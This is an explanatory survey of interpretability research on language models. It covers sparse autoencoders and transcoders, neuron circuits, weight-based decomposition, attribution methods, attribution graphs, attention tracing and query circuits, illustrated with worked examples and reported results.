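Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right directions by training them on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK reproduced 67% of the variation in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among its features. TopK, a stricter design that keeps a fixed number of features active for every example,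 found 99.9% of the true directions.

Real concepts vary greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues made some directions much more common than others, TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three designs found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four reproduced 71% of the variation. When a prediction concerns a rare subject, the features most specific to that subject are therefore the most likely to be missing from the explanation.

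Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In some, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values or close to them. In others, the encoder weights stayed random. The handicapped autoencoders came surprisingly close on four standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
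| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting a feature's activity from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test swaps feature activations between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still describe Parisians as speaking French. The label test matters most for readable explanations, because it shows that features can have accurate labels even when their directions barely moved from their random starting values. An accurate label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature in its computation.

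The part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce also affects the model's performance. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, studied how the small model Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the error nodes, which represent this unreproduced part, severely damaged performance in the residual stream but did less harm in the attention and MLP outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a finding that when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features stood in for the activations of a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

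### What defenders can reply

Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising the tests, not passing judgement on sparse autoencoders. TopK scored nearly perfectly when the directions were equally common, which shows that recovery is possible, at least under favourable conditions.

The most successful kind of handicapped autoencoder was also less random than it sounds, because its directions could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept, so there was plenty of room to learn. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions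 did much worse. At comparable sparsity, they scored 0.57–0.62 on fact editing, against 0.72–0.74 for fully trained ones, and one reproduced only 58% of the variation.

Two dictionaries trained from different starting values can learn different features without either being wrong, because a layer may represent more concepts than one dictionary can hold. Researchers can test the features in a particular explanation by intervening on them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that ablating a few features in Pythia-70M could drastically reduce performance, while a similar effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

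These replies support using dictionary features to form useful hypotheses about a model. They give less support to using them for a complete explanation of one prediction, which must also account for whatever remains unlabelled.

### Neurons reconsidered

The main argument for dictionary features was that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful units of explanation. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's success at subject-verb agreement, but the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of that success.

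Arora and colleagues traced much of this gap to the choice of unit. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, in which every number mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the MLP mixes them, and this change alone made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching, which estimates each neuron's effect more accurately.

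The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs, with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average value. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are the network's own units. The results were similar for two Gemma-2 models.

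A small circuit of neurons may still be hard to label. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer, "Austin". They picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer.

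Individual neurons matched their group names only loosely. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the automatic label "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. We would expect this if each neuron takes part in several directions and a group of neurons together picks out one. Some neurons nevertheless have a clear role. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

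Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections. Even after they narrowed the search to 1,000 neurons, circuits needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Their neuron circuits also leave out the attention heads that carry information about the subject to the verb. Neurons do seem able to form small circuits, at least for these tasks, despite the older claim that each one responds to too many unrelated things. But many individual neurons still lack a reliable label.

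### Dividing the weights

Neurons and features describe a network's activations, while another approach divides up the weights that compute them. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this approach in 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the computation it required later that year. Their 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first version applied to a complete language model.

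VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component c measures how far the incoming activations x point along v_c, then adds that amount of u_c to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) expresses the component's contribution on one token as g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is zero if the component does not matter for that token.

Superposition makes the factor g_c necessary. In the three-concept layer, a component that detects French gives −0.5 on a text about law. A later ReLU sets this negative value to zero, so removing the component on that text changes nothing.

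A second network learns to predict the importance of each component on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few components as possible are important. It also scales the unimportant components down by varying amounts and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Bushnaq and colleagues choose some of these amounts at random and search for others that change the output the most.

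Testing different combinations of components reveals those that cancel out. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant components together would miss them. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. Testing different combinations also discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, the other nine would distort the output whenever the test left them on. In practice, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number available by a factor of eight.

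Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available components, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. A language model judged the components' coherence by trying to pick out a text that did not belong among texts for the same component. With very low importance values discarded, the components scored about as well as transcoder features.

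Weight components also show why attention heads can be poor units. A head's attention is computed by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues found one component of the query weights and one of the key weights that together favour recent tokens, and both extend over several heads in the second layer. Of the query components they tested, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. One head in that layer attends mainly to the previous token, but labelling it a "previous-token head" would describe only part of the mechanism, because other heads do some of the same work.

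These components come closer to the network's own units than dictionary features do, because they add up to the original weights except for a small remainder that training pushes towards zero. They still have weaknesses:

- Some components take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the measurement along v_c is positive or negative.
- When only the important components are active, the model performs about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training.
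- A longer search finds combinations that break the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

With 205 components per position, a ten-token prompt involves about 2,000 components, far too many to read. Tracing only the components that affect one answer would shorten the list. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) moves toward this by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts, which also takes much less computation.

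### Measuring each component's strength

Once we have chosen the units, we need a strength for each. The most direct method is activation patching, the swap between prompts that researchers also use to test circuits. For a component n, it measures how the output L on prompt x changes with the activation from prompt x′:

c(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

This is a real intervention, but it takes a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a full survey of a ten-token prompt would take more than 360,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

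ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. However, it can be inaccurate when swapping activations between prompts changes them a lot, because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules for transformers hold certain quantities constant, including attention weights and the scale used in normalisation. Suppose, for example, that a layer holds (3, 4) on the original prompt and (−3, 4) on the other, and the next step divides both numbers by the vector's length, which is 5 in both cases. The swap changes the first output from 0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. The gradient at the original point is 0.128, so attribution patching predicts −6 × 0.128, or about −0.77. RelP holds the length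 at 5 and predicts −6/5 = −1.2, which matches the actual change.

RelP does worse when the swap changes the vector's length. Replacing (3, 4) with (3, 0) raises the first output from 0.6 to 1. RelP predicts no change, while the gradient predicts a rise of 0.38.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of two-names prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Estimates can correlate highly with measured effects and still have the wrong scale, so an explanation that gives effects in logits still requires direct interventions on the components it names. On the MIB benchmark, which uses whole heads and MLPs as units, Arora and colleagues found no overall advantage for RelP. RelP and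 a plain gradient estimate had the same average CMD for Llama 3.1, 0.08.

Shapley values can also assign strengths to internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, 2026) tested this on film reviews, using a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the autoencoder's features, then used SHAP to explain the classifiers' outputs. To check the results, they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

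For a classifier with one hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The three methods agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effect and no detectable correlation with its direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. SHAP distinguished the affected features from others with a score of 0.79 when they added a clause that expressed sentiment, but 0.52 when they deleted the only sentiment word (0.5 is chance). They suspect a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect.

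The Shapley values in this experiment describe a classifier that the researchers added, which is the shortcut that nativeness rules out, but the interventions act on GPT-2 itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Shapley values fail in general.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with good units and accurate strengths, more than one explanation may pass every test. Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

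h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The activation of h1 is 0, 1 or 2. We could label h1 "at least one input", counting 1 and 2 as yes. If we also label h2 "both inputs", the network computes "at least one but not both". We could instead label h1 "exactly one input", counting only 1 as yes, and treat the output as a copy of h1. Both accounts fit all four inputs.

An intervention can tell the two accounts apart. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give h1 its activation from (1, 0), then h1 and h2 are both 1 and the output is −1. The second account predicts 1, so it fails. The first predicts "no", so it passes if we count any output of zero or less as "no".

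Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that interventions do not always settle the matter. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which was small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Some researchers look for a circuit and then interpret its parts, while others start with an algorithm and search for a place where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both:

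- Starting with circuits, they found several that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit.
- Starting with algorithms, they found more than one that matched the network under every intervention they tested, and more than one set of neurons that could carry out the same algorithm.

They counted two explanations as incompatible only if they covered the same behaviour and simplified the network in the same way, but differed in the algorithm or its location. An account of neurons and an account of whole layers would count as compatible, because they describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

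Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, and several explanations can do so equally well. This view seems right for someone who wants to repair a model and can test the repair. It is less satisfactory for someone who asks whether the network used a particular step to reach a decision, because one explanation that meets the pragmatic standard may include that step and another may not.

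A stricter test could eliminate some of the rival explanations. VPD's requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination is stricter than most, but Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as an open philosophical question whether large networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all. There may be more than one way to divide the unique arithmetic behind a prediction into labelled steps, so it is safer to speak of an explanation that has passed certain tests than of *the* explanation. Méloux and colleagues could look for rivals only because their network was tiny. Nobody can yet tell how many other explanations would pass the same tests for a language model.

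## Tracing one prediction through an ordinary language model

A large language model may have many valid explanations, but producing even one is hard. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method that works on models not trained to be readable. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of one prompt to the next token. The steps are transcoder features, so the graphs share the usual faults of dictionary features, such as splitting and absorption. Ameisen and colleagues tried the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

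### A transcoder that writes to every later layer

A standard transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

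The vector a^ℓ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output, y^ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between the two, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity.

Features that write to many layers shorten the explanation because language models often amplify the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so old information must be amplified repeatedly or new information will overwhelm it. A separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer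 1.

This shortcut can also hide real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The shorter graph omits all of this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the cross-layer account is unfaithful if the model itself works this way.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

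The simplest test of a transcoder is to substitute it for all of the model's MLPs and run the result, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's in about 50% of cases. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their predictions differ partly because errors accumulate. Each imitated layer passes on slightly wrong activations, so the next layer receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

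### An exact match on one prompt

A replacement model can explain the original model's answer only if it gives the same answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that reproduces the original exactly. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation scales, and hold these fixed. They then subtract the features' output from each MLP's real output at every token position and add the difference to the replacement as a constant. If the MLP's output along some direction is 3.0 and the features produce 2.6, the constant is 0.4. This constant appears in the graph as an error node.

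With these corrections, every activation and logit equals the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with no active features would match just as exactly, with its error nodes carrying the whole output of every MLP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes the exact match to error nodes that absorb whatever the transcoder misses.

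Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the effect of one feature on another linear. An attention head then moves information between tokens in fixed proportions, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source. The weight w_(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t that pass through the residual stream and attention heads without going through another feature. Edges from words and error nodes have a similar formula. The total input to the target, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

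h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

Suppose a feature has three inputs. The first source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so its edge is 3. The second has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, so its edge is −2. The third edge comes from an error node and is 0.5. The total input is 1.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, the feature is active, with an activation of 1.5.

The summation property therefore holds at every feature in the graph as well as at the output, so a reader can work back from the logit one step at a time. The earlier disputes about how to share credit do not arise within a step, because integrated gradients and Shapley values would give the same numbers as the edges for a linear sum measured from zero.

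An edge can still differ from the effect of removing its source. In the example, removing the edge of 3 leaves an input of −1.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activation falls by 1.5, half the size of the edge.

Every graph contains the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and then group similar features by hand. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the same kind of graph for other models that have transcoders and lets users change feature values to see how the output responds.

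### The "National Digital Analytics Group" example

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with the single token "DAG". The graph contains a path for each of the three words whose initial was still missing. Features active on "Digital" excite features that promote a D as the next letter. Features active on "Analytics" do the same for an A after that, and those on "Group" for a final G. These letter features excite others that promote "DA" followed by any letter, or "DAG" itself, and together they raise the logit for "DAG". Two other groups of features raise it too, one that responds to being inside an acronym and one that responds to an N at the start of an acronym.

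Each step in this description is a set of features that the researchers grouped together. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers grouped these three because only the initial D matters on this prompt.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph does not cover.

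To test the account, the researchers returned to the original model and reversed the sign of each group's activations. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The "DA" features weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was reversed, as the graph implies. But reversing the "DA" features or the feature for the middle A hardly changed the logit for "DAG". The middle A group has only one feature, compared with six for D, and it affects the logit indirectly. When the researchers multiplied that feature's activation by −5 instead of −1, the logit did change.

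These results support the order of the steps in the graph, but they do not show the agreement in size that Madsen and colleagues require. Ameisen and colleagues mainly checked whether each effect had the right direction. They also tried interventions at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect.

### How much of a graph has a label

The two coverage scores for attribution graphs both start by ignoring the signs of the edges and rescaling them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the words of the prompt through features all the way to the logit. The completeness score considers each node separately. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the share of a node's inputs that come from features or words, averaged over nodes in proportion to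 their influence on the logit:

completeness = Σ_t I_t (1 − e_t) / Σ_t I_t

Here e_t is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and I_t is the node's influence on the logit. The logit has an influence of 1.

In a hypothetical graph, the logit receives 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature receives half of its input from a word and half from another error node.

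replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

Error nodes are the source of 60% of the influence on the logit, 20% directly and 40% through the feature. The completeness score is higher because it counts the feature's input to the logit as fully explained and counts the feature's own unexplained input separately, as a partial loss.

Ameisen and colleagues' example scores of 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness come from a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". These scores are for the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders for each layer, they are 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement score differs much more because errors can enter at every step on a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps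 and 41% after four.

Newer transcoders have higher scores on some models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Because the models and prompts differ, the rise from 0.61 to 0.8 can't be attributed entirely to progress. The scores also depend on text length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* measured them on 300 conversations, using a different kind of feature, and both increased as the conversations grew longer, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features.

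In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. A simple design allows ten active features in each of the 36 layers. They instead kept the 360 strongest features across all layers, so the transcoder can use more features in layers that are harder to imitate. Most of the middle layers used 12 to 14 active features per token, and the last layer used fewer than one on average.

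| Transcoder for Qwen3-8B | Active features per token | Variation in MLP outputs left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Original design with JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% |
| Strongest 360 features across layers | 360 | 27.07% |

Zhuo and colleagues report that both coverage scores also improved. But on average, more than a quarter of the variation is still unexplained, and the share differs widely between layers. With ten features per layer, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and the new design reduced it by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

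None of these scores applies to the simplified diagram that a person reads. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. Simplifying can greatly reduce faithfulness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted in an earlier study of sparse autoencoder circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the two scores that count only features in labelled groups. These versions are closer to what a reader needs to know, since an unlabelled feature explains little more than an error node.

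### Checking graphs against the original model

A graph with high coverage may still misdescribe how the model computes its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Influence also predicted changes in the model's output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

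A rank correlation shows that features with more influence in the graph usually have larger effects, but it doesn't test whether the graph gets the sizes of those effects right. The comparison also ignored whether effects were positive or negative. Some agreement is almost automatic because the graph's edges are computed from the model's own weights. With attention fixed, changing one feature must change the input to the next by nearly the amount on the edge, so only effects two or more steps away really test the graph.

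One such test used the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. In the graph, one path estimates the approximate size of the answer while another computes its last digit from 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This answer fits the graph, since the size path still indicates a number in the nineties and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

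A broader test compared how the same change spread through the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and had a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, their directions diverged gradually, but their sizes could become extremely different.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation is the main cause of the difference in size. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes normalisation divide by a larger number, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they left less activity unexplained. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about the effect of an early feature on a much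 later one.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) suggest that transcoder features may be more trustworthy when they are near copies of individual neurons. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many such features, with input and output weights that closely matched a neuron's. In late layers, these features accounted for around half of all feature activity. They tended to reappear when training started from different random values, and they responded to small input changes much as the real MLP did. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's responses.

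Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and trained a linear correction for the output. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. A lower reconstruction error, which is what the Qwen3-8B table reports, therefore does not guarantee a more faithful replacement.

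Transcoders still have some advantages. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never responded most to the phrase. Some transcoders also gave graphs with higher replacement scores than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results weaken the claim that a graph needs transcoder features, but they do not show that neurons can supply every label.

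### Where attention goes, and why

Some graphs trace a path from the prompt to the answer without showing why the model gave that answer. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not explain why the model drew on that word. The reason presumably has to do with the "Aunt" before it. Researchers call this kind of repetition induction, and earlier work had already explained it in much smaller models.

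The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), the model chooses B. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Coverage scores cannot reveal this kind of omission because they count an edge carried by fixed attention as fully explained. A direct edge from the word "Sally" to the answer therefore raises the replacement score.

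Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head scores each earlier token by comparing that position's residual stream with the current one's. If a sparse autoencoder writes each residual stream as a sum of features, the score multiplies out into pairs, just as (a + b)(c + d) becomes ac + ad + bc + bd:

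score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for constants and errors

The features at the current position have activations a_i and directions v_i, and those at the earlier position have activations b_j and directions v_j. The matrix W_QK comes from the head's weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score.

A reader also needs to know which heads carry a given edge. In the original graphs, an edge can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. If each layer offers ten heads and a direct route, an edge can cross five layers in about 160,000 ways. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and can be split among that layer's heads. But they lose the linear treatment of MLPs.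 An edge through an MLP is now calculated from a gradient, which may be accurate only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible for "Sally" responded to two matches, a general one for names and one specific to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier copied the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the position of "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at that position, but only in the calculation of attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

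They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active on its tokens. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C, and they think the results confirm it. The graph only partly explains how the model recognised the correct answer. It connects the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

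A third example shows how attention can be the main part of a computation. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in separate prompts, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and others did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

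The method explains attention scores but not yet the final attention weights. Each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other token has a low score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions for those tokens too, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections from GPT-2, which leaves less attention to explain. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the explanation involved five heads instead of more than forty. These shorter explanations apply to the retrained model, not to the original GPT-2.

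### Features that stay inactive and words without features

Attribution graphs contain only active features, but a prediction sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer. When a question mentions someone the model has learned about, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these features. The graph for such a question omits this suppression because the suppressed features are inactive.

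Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an unknown person, such as "Michael Batkin". They focused on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. This works if someone can guess a useful comparison. Tens of millions of features are inactive for any one prompt, and nearly all of them are irrelevant.

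Error nodes cause a more visible failure. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. Larger transcoders generally raise coverage, but with diminishing returns. Unusual prompts like this one are often those a safety investigator would most want explained.

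### Query circuits

*Query Circuits*, by Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, avoids error nodes because it doesn't use a transcoder. Its circuits consist of the model's own attention heads, MLPs, and the connections between them. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 such connections, and the aim is to find a few thousand that nearly reproduce the model's answer to one question.

Wu and Barez run the model on the question and on an altered version that lacks the important information. For multiple-choice questions, they keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". They then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two runs, and the highest-ranked connections form the circuit.

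Earlier faithfulness scores can reach tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, so Wu and Barez use one that stays between 0 and 1:

NDF = 1 − min( |L_model − L_circuit| / |L_model − L_altered| , 1 )

L is the correct option's logit minus the average logit of the other options. If the model's L is 3 on the real question and 1 on the altered one, and the circuit's L is 2.2 on the real question, the score is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. A circuit with an L of 3.8 would also score 0.6, because overshooting counts as an error.

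Estimates from a single question were unreliable. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a circuit needed about 200,000 connections, more than half of the model, to reach a score of 0.6. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o reword each question nine ways. They built a circuit from each of the ten versions and kept the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question.

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Average score on MMLU |
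|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original question only | 200,000 | 51.7% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, best of ten circuits | 5,000 | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, best of ten circuits | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.4 |

The figure for Llama-3-8B comes from astronomy questions alone. Luck explains only a little of the gain from choosing the best of ten circuits. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections.

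A score of 0.6 means that the circuit's lead differs from the model's by 40% of the total effect of the question. In a medical example, the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.81 and the circuit gave it 0.56. When Wu and Barez deleted the circuits from the model, the rest scored poorly. This is weak evidence that they had found the right connections, because the model scored just as poorly without the less accurate circuits found by other methods.

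The units in a query circuit, unlike transcoder features, are part of the network itself, but they come without labels. A person can learn very little from a list of 5,000 connections between attention heads and MLPs. To add labels, Wu and Barez ran sparse autoencoders on the components of some smaller circuits in GPT-2 small. The model tends to continue "The doctor said that" with "he", and a circuit of 100 connections for this prompt contained features related to medicine, men and women. Wu and Barez could not always tell which attention head a feature belonged to, because no one had published autoencoders for individual heads.

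They then tested whether more accurate circuits lead to more useful labels. For 32 prompts with a strong gender bias, they took the best and worst of ten circuits and switched off the gender-related features found in each. This reduced the bias by 0.81 nats on average with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. Labelling was still largely manual, and the method handles only single-token answers, such as the letter of an option.

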